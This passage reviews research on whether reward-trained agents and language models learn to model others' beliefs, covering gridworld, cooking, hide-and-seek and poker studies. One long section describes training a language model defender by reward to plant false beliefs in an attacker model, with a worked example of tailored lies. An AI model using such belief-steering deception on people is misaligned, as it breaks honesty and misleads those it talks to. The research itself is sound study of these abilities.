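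A rule that works on every trial in the narrow training set explains much of that failure. The rule is to pick the large treat when alone and the small treat when an opponent is present. A network that learns only this picks the small treat when the opponent is mistaken, even if the large one is free. With other training sets too, the networks were nearly perfect on new kinds of opponent when the best size of treat was the same as in training, and poor otherwise. Michelson and colleagues conclude that the networks tended to learn "shallow mechanical patterns".

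Reward for winning would probably not have helped with the narrow set, because the rule already earns the maximum reward there, as alternating does in the heads-and-tails game.

Michelson and colleagues' summary of earlier experiments says that chimpanzees could tell informed, uninformed and misinformed rivals apart when there was only one treat, but not when there were two and the rival knew about one but was wrong or ignorant about the other.

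A later study tried to find out which step of the reasoning causes the trouble. Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, wrote a program by hand that solves every Standoff trial. It has separate components for the following questions:

- where the treats are at each step;
- whether a wall blocks the opponent's view;
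- where the player thinks the treats ended up, and where the opponent thinks they did;
- which box the opponent will choose, and which box the player should choose.

The researchers then replaced one component of the program at a time with a small neural network and kept the rest. The network had to learn its part from the correct final choice alone, with no labels for what the opponent saw or believed. This made it closer to an agent that learns from reward than to the agents in other grid games that researchers have rewarded directly for their beliefs about others. It still had much more help than a player that learns only from winning, because every trial included the correct box and the rest of the program already handled the other reasoning steps.

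Training began with trials without an opponent, then added fully informed opponents, then opponents that had never seen the large treat. The hardest test set contained all the remaining cases, including every case in which the opponent held a false belief.

Results varied widely between components. The component for the opponent's beliefs generalized to the hardest set after training on the first three kinds of trial. None of its training trials included an opponent with a false belief, yet it learned to give the treat's location as wherever the opponent had last seen it. This is the most encouraging result on belief modelling in the Standoff work. However, the designers had already given the network a component for the opponent's beliefs and accurate information about what the opponent had seen.

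The component that had to detect when a wall blocked the opponent's view generalized worst. After training on the simpler trials, the program got only 40 to 52 percent of the hardest set right, compared with 20 percent for random choices. Detection is easy, since the wall is plainly visible in the input, but the network had trouble learning which moments mattered, probably because the simpler trials never penalized it for ignoring some of them.

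In the grid game, each time the agent eats, the reward reveals what the dominant agent could see. In Standoff, the network gets this information only indirectly. Blocking the opponent's view affects what it believes, that belief affects which box it chooses, and only that choice affects the right answer. Many wrong ideas about what the opponent saw lead to the same box, so the network gets no correction for them.

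The researchers also tried to use the player's own experience, following *simulation theory*, the idea from psychology that people understand others by running their own mental processes as if they were in the other's place. They had the player and the simulated opponent use the same network for the same step, such as working out where the treats had ended up. Sharing networks gave little or no improvement, and no version that learned the two sides' components together generalized consistently to the hardest set.

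One likely reason is that the player always sees everything, so its own beliefs are never false and it can't learn from its own experience how a blocked view leads to an error. The researchers tried to supply that experience by hiding random steps from the player during training. This helped the component that tracks where the treats are, but did not consistently help the others.

The failures don't prove that small networks can't learn to model false beliefs. The components were very simple, and Michelson and colleagues suggest that networks better suited to sequences might do better. They also note that training on correct answers leaves out the social interaction from which people learn. An agent that learned from reward in the full game could explore and meet mistaken opponents in proportions that make the shortcuts fail.

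### When does an agent need to know about the other player?

The best test of when such representations arise comes from a cooperative game. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained agents in a version of the video game Overcooked, where two cooks share a kitchen and a reward for each soup they deliver. Neither cook gains by misleading the other, so the study doesn't address deception, but it does vary the conditions that should matter in theory.

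The work consists of two tasks, preparing ingredients and serving soup. Partners differ in how fast they are at each, and the agent has to learn this by working with them. The agent has an extra action that sets which task its partner works on, so it should assign a partner who is slow at preparing but quick at serving to serve. Its reward comes from soups, apart from some extra points early in training for steps such as putting onions in the pot.

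The researchers compared this agent with two others that also had a memory, one that trained with a single partner throughout and one that trained with the full range of partners but couldn't tell them what to do. They then paired all three with new partners and trained probes to read the partner's speed at each task from each agent's memory.

At the start of a game, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they became more accurate as the agents saw more of their partners. They worked best on the agent that had trained with varied partners and could direct them, and much less well on the agent that had trained with just as many partners but couldn't direct them. That agent's memory contained even less information about its partner's speed than the memory of the agent trained with only one partner.

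This fits the theory well, since an agent that can't assign tasks has less use for knowing which task suits its partner. Similarly, the appendix reports that when the agent itself was too fast, it had less incentive to learn about its partner and settled on a way of working that ignored the partner's abilities. When it was too slow, it struggled to learn an effective policy at all. The researchers chose a speed between the two, so the result depends partly on a setting that makes the partner matter.

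The agents also used what they had learned. Agents trained with varied partners delivered more soup than those trained with one, and more often gave each partner the task that partner was faster at. In another experiment, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a game for one with the opposite strengths. After the swap, soup production recovered, the agent moved the new partner to the other task, and its memory shifted towards the states it normally had with partners of that kind.

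A version of the agent that could sense only its own square and what it was carrying still learned to adapt to its partners. They differed in how often they acted at random, which it could infer only from the reward and what happened to its own work. It delivered 9.43 soups per game on average, compared with 5.8 for a similar agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory.

The probe results need careful interpretation. Probes also recovered some information about speed from the memory of an agent trained with only one partner, which had no reason to learn how partners differ, so part of what they detected was probably just a trace of recent events. An agent that directs its partner may also remember its own instructions. Because it tends to give partners the task they are faster at, a probe could predict their speed from those instructions. The agent must have learned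 something about the partner to choose the instructions, but the gap between agents with and without control may overstate how much more the agents with control knew. Unlike Ostrow and colleagues, Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the agents' memory to see whether their choices changed.

Speed at a task is also not a belief, and the agent never needed to know what its partner thought. In a competitive game, the nearest equivalent to choosing the partner's task would be changing what the rival sees, such as by closing a door before moving the food. The agent could then benefit from causing a false belief, and a probe could test whether the agent's memory records where the rival thinks the food is.

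## Does a language model rewarded only for fooling an attacker learn what the attacker believes?

Researchers have tested this directly in only one task, where the model's written estimates of what the attacker knew became more accurate. It is less clear whether the model learned a new ability, or whether it fooled more attackers because its estimates had improved.

*Playing Along* (Patil, 2026), presented at a symposium of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a task called ToM-SB, short for "ToM for Steering Beliefs". One language model, the defender, talks to another, the attacker, which tries to extract private facts about an invented person. Refusing to answer would protect the facts, but the defender succeeds only if the attacker leaves believing something false.

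### Why the right lie depends on the attacker

Each scenario has a small closed world of facts, arranged as a tree. In one scenario, there are three companies with three divisions each, and each division has three projects, so an employee called Leo could be working in any of 27 places. He works on Project Nebula in SityCorp's Cloud Services division. The attacker and the defender both see the whole tree, but only the defender sees where Leo works.

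The attacker starts by knowing nothing about Leo, only the company, or the company and the division. Whatever it knows is true, and it succeeds if it learns at least one more true fact. A good lie therefore has to agree with everything the attacker already knows without giving away anything new. The table shows what should happen if the defender tells the truth down to some level of the tree and lies below it.

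| First false detail | Attacker knows nothing | Attacker knows the company | Attacker knows company and division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Fooled | Spots a contradiction | Spots a contradiction |
| Division | Learns the company | Fooled | Spots a contradiction |
| Project | Learns company and division | Learns the division | Fooled |

Each kind of lie works against only one of the three kinds of attacker. These kinds of attacker are about equally common, so a defender that ignores what the attacker says can expect to succeed about a third of the time, however well it lies. In Kuhn poker, by contrast, a player can work out a safe strategy from the rules alone.

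The attacker in most of the experiments is Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which follows written instructions and does not learn. It keeps a trust score that starts at 5. Vague answers lower the score, and answers that contradict what it knows lower it more. At zero, it decides it has caught a deceiver and ends the conversation. It also stops when it thinks it has its answer, and the researchers cut conversations off after 15 exchanges. While its trust is still 4 or 5, the attacker may reveal a piece of what it knows if the defender asks. Asking is therefore useful, but too many questions use up the trust.

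At every turn, the defender writes down its estimate of what the attacker believes and how much the attacker trusts it, along with a short plan. Then it writes its reply, the only part the attacker sees.

### The conversation about Leo

In the published conversation about Leo, the attacker knew that he worked at SityCorp. The attacker first asked which company he was with, and the defender asked what the attacker already knew. The attacker dodged the question and asked which companies had a record of him. The defender falsely named the other two companies.

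The attacker's trust score fell from 5 to 3, and the attacker replied that neither option matched its information. The defender apologized and said it had also found an entry for Leo in SityCorp's Cybersecurity division. This was the lie the defender needed, with the true company and a false division. The attacker asked for the project, and the defender said it was Project Aegis. As a check, the attacker asked what else that division was working on, and the defender correctly named the other two projects on the tree. The attacker ended the conversation satisfied, with a trust score of 4 and two false beliefs.

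The failures of other defenders show what the task requires. One assumed that the attacker knew nothing about an employee called Carlos and named the wrong company as his employer. The attacker knew the right one but politely replied that its information must be old and asked for the division. The defender wrote that the attacker "completely trusted" the false information, and told two more lies before the attacker stopped trusting it. Another defender faced an attacker that knew nothing and kept asking what it knew until the attacker gave up on it.

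### How the researchers trained the defender

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on 225 scenarios and tested it on another 75. They used two rewards, separately and together.

The fooling reward is 1 if the attacker ends the conversation with a false belief and no new true facts, and 0 otherwise. A language model judges this by comparing the attacker's final belief with the truth, without access to the defender's private notes. This is an outcome reward, but the outcome is itself a belief, as it is for the traitor in a hidden-role game, so the task favours belief modelling more than most games do.

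The belief reward is 1 if the defender correctly identifies what the attacker knew at the start. One step of judging extracts the defender's estimate from its notes, and another compares it with the attacker's actual knowledge. Neither step takes account of whether the lie worked. (*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* also rewards correct answers about beliefs, but it uses fixed question sets.)

For each training scenario, the defender held eight separate conversations. The training method, Dr. GRPO, comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It compares each conversation's reward $R_i$ with the average of its group:

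$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

If two of the eight conversations fool the attacker, the average reward is 0.25, so each success scores +0.75 and each failure scores −0.25. Training then makes the text of the successes more likely and that of the failures less likely. The older method, GRPO, also divides by the spread of the rewards and by the length of the response. Liu and colleagues found that dividing by the spread gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions, and that dividing by length penalizes long failures too lightly.

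The score $A_i$ applies to all the text the defender produced in a conversation, including its notes, so a reward for fooling the attacker could improve the estimates even though no one grades them. If accurate estimates appear more often in successful conversations than in failed ones, training makes both the lies and the accurate estimates more frequent.

The model learns nothing from a scenario in which all eight conversations have the same result. The untrained model fooled 13.2 percent of the attackers that had some prior knowledge. If all these scenarios were equally hard, all eight attempts would fail in about a third of them.

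### Results with Qwen3-14B

The researchers call a scenario hard if the attacker starts with at least one true fact. They ran two conversations for each of the 75 test scenarios. "Prior knowledge" in the table is the share of conversations in which the defender correctly identified what the attacker knew at the start. "Current belief" is the share of turns in which the defender's estimate matched what the attacker believed at that moment. The figures for the trained Qwen3-14B are averages over three training runs. All numbers are percentages.

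| Defender | Fooling, hard | Fooling, all | Prior knowledge | Current belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, told to mislead | 4.2 | 37.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B, told to estimate beliefs | 13.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 49.3 |
| Same, fine-tuned on its successes | 12.5 | 35.6 | 33.8 | 48.3 |
| Same, fooling reward | 34.4 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 62.4 |
| Same, belief reward | 40.6 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 65.5 |
| Same, both rewards | 42.4 | 51.3 | 58.7 | 64.9 |
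| Gemini 3 Pro, no training | 34.4 | 57.8 | 48.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4, no training | 26.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 | 49.9 |

Rewarding a small open model only for fooling the attacker raised its accuracy about the attacker's prior knowledge by 13 percentage points. Separate training runs differed by only two or three points, so this gain is very unlikely to be chance. The gain brought the model level with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, two leading models at the time, which had the same instructions but no training on the task.

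Rewarding a defender only for its estimates of the attacker's beliefs also made it better at fooling attackers. In hard scenarios, it fooled more of them than a defender rewarded for fooling them. One possible reason is that the untrained model already earned the belief reward in 36 percent of conversations but fooled far fewer of the knowledgeable attackers, so the belief reward gave it more to learn from early on. The combined reward led to slightly more fooled attackers in hard scenarios than the belief reward alone, 42.4 against 40.6 percent, but the difference is too small to mean much.

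Fine-tuning the model on its own successful conversations did not help. The percentages imply that the test had 96 hard conversations and 54 easy ones, so the untrained model must have fooled roughly three-quarters of the attackers that knew nothing. About three in four of its successes were therefore against attackers that any consistent lie would fool. A model that imitates those successes learns mostly how to lie to someone who can't check. Dr. GRPO avoids this by comparing conversations within the same scenario, so an easy success earns little credit.

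The same arithmetic shows that training made the defenders worse at fooling attackers that knew nothing, a decline not visible in the averages. Their success rate against these attackers fell from about 77 percent before training to 69 percent with the fooling reward and 49 percent with the belief reward. Gemini 3 Pro fooled nearly all of them, which explains how it had the best overall rate while only matching the fooling-trained model in hard scenarios. The trained defenders probably lost some of these easy wins by asking an attacker what it knew when it knew nothing.

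The researchers repeated the experiment with another open model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct. Rewarding it for fooling the attacker raised its success rate in hard scenarios from 11.5 to 57.3 percent and its accuracy about the attacker's prior knowledge from 42.0 to 60.7 percent. Using the belief reward instead produced higher scores, 62.5 and 72.0 percent. Training was less stable with this model, and the researchers added rewards for short replies and penalties for badly formatted ones. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment yet.

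### Attackers it had not met

The researchers then changed the attacker's instructions to make it harder to fool. The cross-examiner returns to earlier answers from new angles to check for consistency. The deception-aware attacker has a list of tricks to watch for, including the one used on the Leo attacker, where the defender claims to have several entries and waits to see which one the attacker picks. The bluffing attacker has the same list and also pretends to know things it doesn't. If it knows nothing, it treats every answer as wrong, even the true ones.

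None of the trained defenders in the next table was trained against these attackers. Each cell gives the percentage of hard scenarios in which the defender fooled the attacker, followed by the defender's accuracy about prior knowledge.

| Attacker | Qwen3-14B, no training | Fooling reward | Belief reward | Both rewards | Gemini 3 Pro, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2 / 36.0 | 34.4 / 49.0 | 40.6 / 53.3 | 42.4 / 58.7 | 34.4 / 48.9 |
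| Cross-examiner | 15.6 / 40.7 | 33.3 / 56.0 | 35.4 / 51.3 | 31.2 / 56.0 | 35.4 / 54.0 |
| Deception-aware | 16.7 / 40.7 | 40.6 / 52.7 | 29.2 / 52.0 | 40.6 / 54.0 | 24.0 / 46.0 |
| Bluffing | 19.8 / 22.7 | 45.8 / 34.7 | 39.6 / 32.7 | 34.4 / 28.7 | 20.8 / 24.7 |

Training helped against every attacker, so the defenders had learned more than the habits of one opponent. But the combined reward gave the lowest fooling rate of the three rewards against the cross-examiner, and against the bluffing attacker its rate was 11 points below that of the fooling reward alone. With 96 hard conversations per cell, two rates can easily differ by 10 points through chance, so the order of the three rewards is uncertain. Their lead over the untrained model is in most cases too large to be explained by chance.

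All four attackers are Gemini 3 Flash with different instructions, and the test scenarios have the same three-level structure as the training scenarios. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these defenders would do against a person, or in a conversation without a fixed list of possible answers.

### What the accuracy scores measure

In 54 of the 150 test conversations the attacker had no prior knowledge, so a defender that always assumed this would be right 36 percent of the time. The untrained model also scored exactly 36 percent at judging prior knowledge. It may not have made the same assumption every time, but its average score is no evidence that it could tell attackers apart. With the fooling reward it reached 49.0 percent, clearly above this baseline.

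Against the bluffing attacker, every defender did worse than the baseline, including Gemini 3 Pro. They apparently took the bluffs for real knowledge.

The measure also covers only what the attacker *knows*, since the attacker's starting information is always true. Representing that knowledge is harder than reading a line of sight, but it doesn't require the defender to represent a false belief. The turn-by-turn measure comes closer to testing for this, because the attacker's current belief is false after a successful lie. The fooling reward raised this score too, from 49.3 to 62.4 percent.

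Even so, a defender can get many turns right with the rule "the attacker believes whatever I last told it". This rule fails when the attacker secretly knows better, as it did in the Carlos conversation. Scoring those turns separately would test belief modelling better than averaging over all turns. The researchers treat the turn-by-turn score as a loose upper limit on the defender's theory of mind and rely mainly on the other measure.

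A language model produced both scores, so its mistakes could affect the results. It was told to record only what the defender explicitly wrote and leave the rest blank, so a defender that learned to write fuller notes could score better without knowing more. Since the facts are short names on a known tree, a simple program could check many of the estimates, and people could check a sample of the rest. The fooling reward never depended on the belief scores, so the model trained on that reward had no incentive to tailor its writing to the scoring model.

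### Asking, instructions and earlier training

The trained defenders could have become better at inferring what attackers knew, or better at getting attackers to tell them. Their conversations did get longer, from an average of 3.1 exchanges to 4.0 with the fooling reward and 4.7 with the belief reward. The researchers describe successful defenders that asked early, while trust was high, and based their lies on the answers. One attacker revealed that an employee called Chloe worked in Quantum Systems, and the defender immediately gave a false department and team within that division.

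Asking a well-timed question is useful, and a defender that remembers the attacker's answer does represent what the attacker knows. But remembering an answer is much easier than inferring what someone knows from hints. Comparing only conversations in which the attacker never stated what it knew would show how much of the gain came from inference.

The researchers also trained on the belief reward for 50 percent longer than usual, and the defender ended up only asking questions. It fooled only 26.0 percent of attackers overall, fewer than before any training. Its accuracy about prior knowledge was 50.7 percent, no better than the 53.3 percent average after training of normal length.

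All the trained defenders had instructions to estimate the attacker's beliefs at every turn, to ask if they didn't know what the attacker knew, and not to attempt a lie before finding out, so they did not have to discover the value of asking. The fooling reward may therefore have taught the model mainly to follow these instructions more reliably and to judge when to stop asking. The study includes no model that received the fooling reward without being asked about beliefs. Such a model would be the closest equivalent to a poker program that learns only from winning.

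The defender may also have learned to model beliefs from its earlier training on human text. Liu and colleagues found that a model famous for learning to reconsider its own answers through reinforcement learning already did so before that training. The defender went through the training scenarios once, for a total of 1,800 conversations, whereas the small network that learned what a rival could see needed 20 million steps. Such short training is very unlikely to have taught the defender that other people know different things. More likely, the reward made it apply an ability it already had. If so, reward for winning can still strengthen belief modelling in a model that already does some.

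### Did better estimates cause the better lies?

The researchers call belief modelling "a key driver of success", partly because defenders who estimated the attacker's beliefs more accurately also fooled more attackers. They report a correlation of 0.92 between accuracy and success in hard scenarios. The results in the table give about the same correlation among defenders that faced the same attacker. Across all 20 results, the correlation is only about 0.45, because defenders often fooled the bluffing attacker while misjudging what it knew.

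Even a correlation of 0.92 across defenders would not show that accurate estimates of the attacker's beliefs caused the defenders' success. Training changed several things, including how many questions the defender asked and how it responded to objections, and any of these could have improved both its estimates and its fooling rate. The belief reward provides better evidence, since it never rewarded a successful lie and still tripled the fooling rate in hard scenarios. But this reward also encouraged the defender to ask questions, and the defender could have used the answers to shape its next lie whether or not it first wrote an accurate estimate.

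The defender's notes from the Leo conversation show how far its lies could diverge from its estimates of the attacker's beliefs. Just before naming SityCorp, the true company, it wrote that the attacker suspected there were other entries for Leo, and that the defender should offer more options "while avoiding the true company". It had not written that the attacker knew about SityCorp, yet its reply was the right one for an attacker that did. Xie and colleagues note that a prediction a model states before acting need not have caused the action.

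A simpler rule would have produced the same reply: start with a false company and, whenever the attacker objects, concede one level of the tree and lie about the next. A defender following this rule keeps a crude record of the attacker's knowledge by counting objections, much as the player in the heads-and-tails game only had to remember the difference between two counts. It would do well against honest objections, but an attacker that objects to everything would mislead it and might get it to reveal true facts.

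The results against the bluffing attacker fit this explanation. When that attacker knew nothing, the untrained model fooled it in 59 percent of conversations, but the three defenders trained against the original attacker fooled it in only 24 to 31 percent. The trained defenders may have learned to treat objections as a sign of knowledge. This evidence is not decisive, because a defender that models beliefs well could also fall for a convincing bluff.

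Finally, the researchers used both rewards to train a defender against the bluffing attacker itself. The defender's fooling rate in hard scenarios rose from 19.8 to 34.4 percent, while its accuracy about prior knowledge rose only from 22.7 to 25.3 percent. Given the size of the test, these gains amount to 14 more successful lies and four more correct estimates.

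## Does better play show that a language model is tracking its opponent's beliefs?

Better play is weak evidence that a language model is tracking its opponent's beliefs, because a model can win more without representing them. It may become harder to predict, or find a habit in its opponent that a simple rule exploits. Xie and colleagues ran the clearest test, in which language models played against programs whose beliefs the researchers could read at every round. Training made one model play much better, but its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were still less accurate than always guessing one half. Defenders rewarded for fooling an attacker are a partial exception, because they improved at both lying and estimating the attacker's beliefs.

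### Opponents with known beliefs

The game is the two-place hide-and-seek described earlier, scored +1 and −1, so random play averages zero. A match lasts 50 rounds, and most results are averages over 20 matches.

Three of the opponents are simple. One favours a particular side, one keeps a running estimate of what each choice earns, and one follows win-stay, lose-shift. The others are *k*-ToM players, where *k* is the number of levels at which the player reasons about others. Xie and colleagues call them ToM0, ToM1 and ToM2.

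Before each round, a k-ToM opponent calculates $b$, its belief that the language model will pick the first hiding place, and $q$, the probability that the opponent itself will pick that place. A seeker goes where it expects the other player to be and a hider avoids that place, so $b$ and the opponent's role determine $q$. In the recorded matches used for testing, $b$ was typically about 0.11 away from one half and $q$ about 0.24 away, so the opponent's choices favored one place more strongly than its expectations did.

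Following $b$ over time requires more than its value at one moment. A learner that has seen one left and one right expects left half the time, and so does a learner that has seen ten of each, but one more left will change the first learner's expectation much more. The program therefore has to store how certain it is as well as what it expects. ToM0 stores two numbers, ToM1 stores 13 and ToM2 stores 37.

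Xie and colleagues divide a player's task into a chain:

$$h_t \longrightarrow \hat{q}_t \longrightarrow \mathrm{BR}(\hat{q}_t) \longrightarrow a_t \longrightarrow r_t$$

The player uses the history $h_t$ to form a forecast $\hat{q}_t$ of the opponent's move. It then works out the best reply for its role, makes its choice $a_t$ and receives the payoff $r_t$. The model need not follow these steps internally, but the researchers can score each one separately.

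We can infer little about a forecast from the payoff, because all forecasts on the same side of one half lead to the same choice. But a small difference that crosses one half can greatly reduce the payoff. If a hider picks the first place with probability 0.8, a seeker that forecasts 0.55 earns 0.6 points on average, while one that forecasts 0.45 loses 0.6.

Models can also fail to act on their own predictions. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, had to write down the opponent's next move and then its own best reply. It gave the right reply to its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 rounds as a hider but in only 394 as a seeker, even though a seeker just has to copy its prediction. Training that fixed only this step would raise the model's payoff without improving its predictions.

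### Better play, poor belief reports

The researchers fine-tuned this model on 9,600 decisions, each labelled with the choice that would have won the round. This was supervised training on correct actions, not reward for winning. Before fine-tuning, the model lost an average of 13.5 points a match to ToM2 as seeker and 14.4 as hider. Afterwards, it won an average of 2.3 points as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider.

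Random play would have earned about the same as the trained model. The untrained model was evidently predictable enough for ToM2 to exploit, and training may mainly have made it less predictable. The improvement also carried over only partly to an unfamiliar opponent. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model gained 1.9 points a match as seeker but lost 14.7 as hider.

A second version learned to write down the opponent's strategy, the opponent's next move and the best reply before choosing. It also played better in both roles. The researchers then gave this version six recorded matches of ten rounds each and asked about the opponent. They scored its answers by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the answer and the true probability. Its error on the opponent's belief was 0.016, compared with 0.011 for answering one half every time. Its error in forecasting the opponent's move had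 fallen from 0.168 to 0.131, but answering one half every time would have scored 0.052.

Six matches are a small sample, and the questions had a different format from the game. The model had also never practised stating probabilities, so it may have had information that it couldn't report. Sobotka and colleagues found this kind of gap when they compared models' answers with probes. The result is therefore stronger evidence that play can improve without accurate belief reports than that the model lacked information about its opponent's beliefs.

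Larger models were not reliably better against ToM2. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters lost 4.9 points a match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion version lost 13.0 and 16.1. Yet without any training on the game, the 72-billion version earned 48 of a possible 50 points in one role in every match against an opponent playing win-stay, lose-shift. A player can beat that strategy in either role just by switching sides every round.

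Asking a model to predict its opponent before choosing also had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5.4's payoff as a hider against ToM2 by 9.0 points a match, but made no clear difference to its payoff as a seeker. Another Qwen2.5 model did about 27 to 32 points worse against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent when it had to write its prediction first.

### What reinforcement learning improved

Xie and colleagues also trained the same small model by reinforcement learning, starting from the version that writes down its predictions. The table shows its average payoff per match after 600 updates.

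| Opponent | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Favours one side | +8.5 | +8.9 |
| Learns what each choice earns | +6.5 | +3.1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +38.3 | +33.4 |
| ToM0 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| ToM1 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| ToM2 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.6 | −17.5 |

The model did very well against the opponent with the simplest habit and roughly broke even against all three k-ToM players, even ToM0, which only tracks how often the model picks each side. A better player could probably have won points from them, since one that knew $q$ exactly could have earned up to about half a point a round in the recorded matches.

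The researchers have no results for the same model just before this training under matching conditions, so the table doesn't show how much the model gained. Their results from earlier in the run show that between 100 and 600 updates, the payoff against win-stay, lose-shift rose by more than 8 points in each role, while the payoff against ToM2 rose by about 3.

The largest part of the reward in this training, just under half, came from correctly predicting the opponent's next move. The rest came from the right reply, the right final choice and a valid format, with no reward for the outcome. The run therefore tested whether rewarding correct predictions and replies leads to good play. Even with this direct signal, the model had little success against opponents that learn.

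Later runs rewarded accurate probabilities. In one, the model learned to reason consistently from poor forecasts. Its written steps agreed with one another more than 99 percent of the time, but its forecasts had an error of 0.117, compared with 0.078 for the constant guess. In another, which added a weak belief reward, the model's payoff as seeker improved from −13.7 to −4.3 while its accuracy at predicting the opponent's moves fell from 70 to 60 percent. That run had only six test matches per role, but it shows how payoff can improve while prediction gets worse.

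### Using a belief and inferring one

GPT-5.4 had no extra training on the game, so its results show what a leading model could already do. In the first test on recorded matches, it had the opponent's exact rules and could carry its own calculations forward from round to round. Its forecasts were within 0.001 of the true probability at 52 of 54 points, so it could do the arithmetic when it knew what to calculate.

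GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to work out the opponent from the history alone. Over 24 recorded matches, its reports of the opponent's belief had a squared error of 0.027, against 0.013 for the constant guess, which means they were typically off by about 0.16 and the constant guess by about 0.11. Reporting the belief didn't reliably improve GPT-5.4's forecast of the next move, which had an error of 0.059 with the belief report and 0.064 without. A predictor trained on such histories had an error of 0.019, so the histories contained useful evidence that GPT-5.4 missed.

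In a separate test with 54 decisions from six matches, the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of the opponent's belief with the true one. The model then chose the best action in 52 decisions (96.3 percent), up from 36 (66.7 percent). Beliefs taken from other matches did not help in the same way, and the true beliefs saved an average of 0.30 points a round compared with them.

A seeker that expects the other player to be on the left will probably go left, so knowing the seeker's belief is enough to choose well. The test shows that GPT-5.4 can use a correct belief, which is much easier than inferring one.

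A constant guess of 0.5 is also hard to beat when beliefs stay close to 0.5. If the opponent's belief is 0.6, a report of 0.8 is on the correct side of 0.5 but has four times the squared error of a report of 0.5. A player could therefore track beliefs well enough to win while scoring badly on this measure. This can't fully explain GPT-5.4's results, though, because the model chose the wrong action in a third of decisions when it relied on its own estimates.

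Direct training on $q$ helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but mainly when the prompt described the opponent. When the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, training cut the model's forecast error from 0.081 to 0.010. In new matches, removing that description raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. After further training with the description left out of half the examples, the error without a description fell to 0.034, compared with 0.049 for a model trained with a description in every example. This further training improved forecasts for ToM1 and ToM2 but worsened them for ToM0. For ToM2, the model still wasn't reliably better than the constant guess.

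All these results come from one game with only two actions, where simple reactive rules could match a belief model. The recorded matches also don't capture how a player's choices change what it sees next. The researchers trained each model only once, so another run might give different results. Xie and colleagues recommend using opponents that simple rules would treat the same but that a player that models beliefs would need to answer differently.

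### GPT-5's depth of reasoning

Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 adjusts its depth of reasoning to its opponent. They did not train any model, so their results concern abilities that GPT-5 already had. It is unknown which part of its earlier training produced those abilities.

Copies of GPT-5 played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that reasoned at one of three levels. As the program's level rose, GPT-5's scores improved, while people's scores fell slightly. The researchers fitted equations to the players' choices and found that GPT-5 most often seemed to reason one level above its opponent, which is the best depth to use. People did this reliably only when the program reasoned at its lowest level.

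This is stronger evidence than a high score because the fitted model must also match how the choices changed from round to round. But the equations that describe GPT-5's choices may not describe how it made them. GPT-5 was also given the last ten rounds as text, while people had to remember them. Copies that reasoned at the right level more often did not score reliably higher, with correlations of 0.12 on one measure and −0.07 on another. However, copies of one model may differ too little for a correlation to show up.

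The same researchers' game between an employee and an employer shows more clearly that play can improve without better prediction. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did over 150 rounds as the employee. Three other models earned much more when the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Of these, GPT-4.1 then predicted better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

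DeepSeek's payoff still rose from 0.36 to 0.50 a round. It had shirked in almost every round without the instruction, but changed its choice in 39 percent of rounds once it was given the instruction. An employer that learns from past choices can easily catch a worker who always shirks, so the instruction probably helped by making DeepSeek less predictable.

### Notes at the poker table

*Readable Minds*, the study of poker bluffs, tested whether agents can form models of their opponents during play. In each of 20 sessions, three copies of Claude Sonnet played 100 hands of Texas hold'em. In half the sessions, the agents could keep written notes from one hand to the next.

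Language models graded the agents' opponent models from 0 to 5. Agents with notes reached levels 3 to 5, usually starting with labels such as "aggressive player" and later predicting what an opponent would do in a given situation. Some notes at the highest level described a belief, for example "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through". Agents without notes stayed at level 0 in every session. Poker advice in the instructions made little difference, which suggests that the agents used a general ability they already had.

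The gap between the two groups is less informative than it looks because the graders assessed the agents' notes, and the agents without memory were told not to write any. Those agents scored 0 because they left no written model of an opponent, but they could still see the game in their context and may have used an unwritten model to play.

The notes were not very accurate either. Of 56 descriptions of how an opponent played, 55 percent got the direction right, which is not reliably better than chance. More emphatic descriptions did tend to be about opponents who differed more from the rest of the table. Three copies of the same model were playing, so there may have been few real differences to find.

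Agents with notes followed a standard tight-aggressive strategy (playing few hands and betting them hard) in 67 percent of their opening decisions, compared with 79 percent for agents without notes. But the study compared whole tables, not agents with and without notes at the same table, so it doesn't show that the notes helped anyone win.

### Does knowing the opponent's program help?

Researchers can test directly whether an opponent model helps by giving a player more or less information and measuring how often it wins. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) does this with 75 computer programs as opponents, across five games that include poker and a version of the video game Snake. A language model watches a hidden program play, can write test opponents to see how it reacts, and then tries to write a program that behaves the same way.

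The researchers measured how much the copy's actions differed from the original's in the same positions. Starting from a very simple program, GPT-5 closed 72 percent of that gap, and the weakest of twelve models closed 34 percent. Writing test opponents mainly helped the stronger models, which designed them to provoke particular behaviour. A weaker model often submitted an opponent that stood still.

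The models then wrote programs to beat 20 of the originals, in four of the games. They wrote some with only the rules, some with the reconstructed code as well, and some with the original code. For all five models in this test, the average win rate was lowest with the rules alone, higher with the reconstruction and highest with the original. Knowing how the opponent plays therefore helps a player win, even when that knowledge is imperfect.

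The benefit was largest for models that did badly when given only the rules. Stronger models often found a winning strategy over five rounds of revision without being told anything about the opponent. A strong player may not need an accurate model of its opponent, so a high win rate is particularly weak evidence that it has one.

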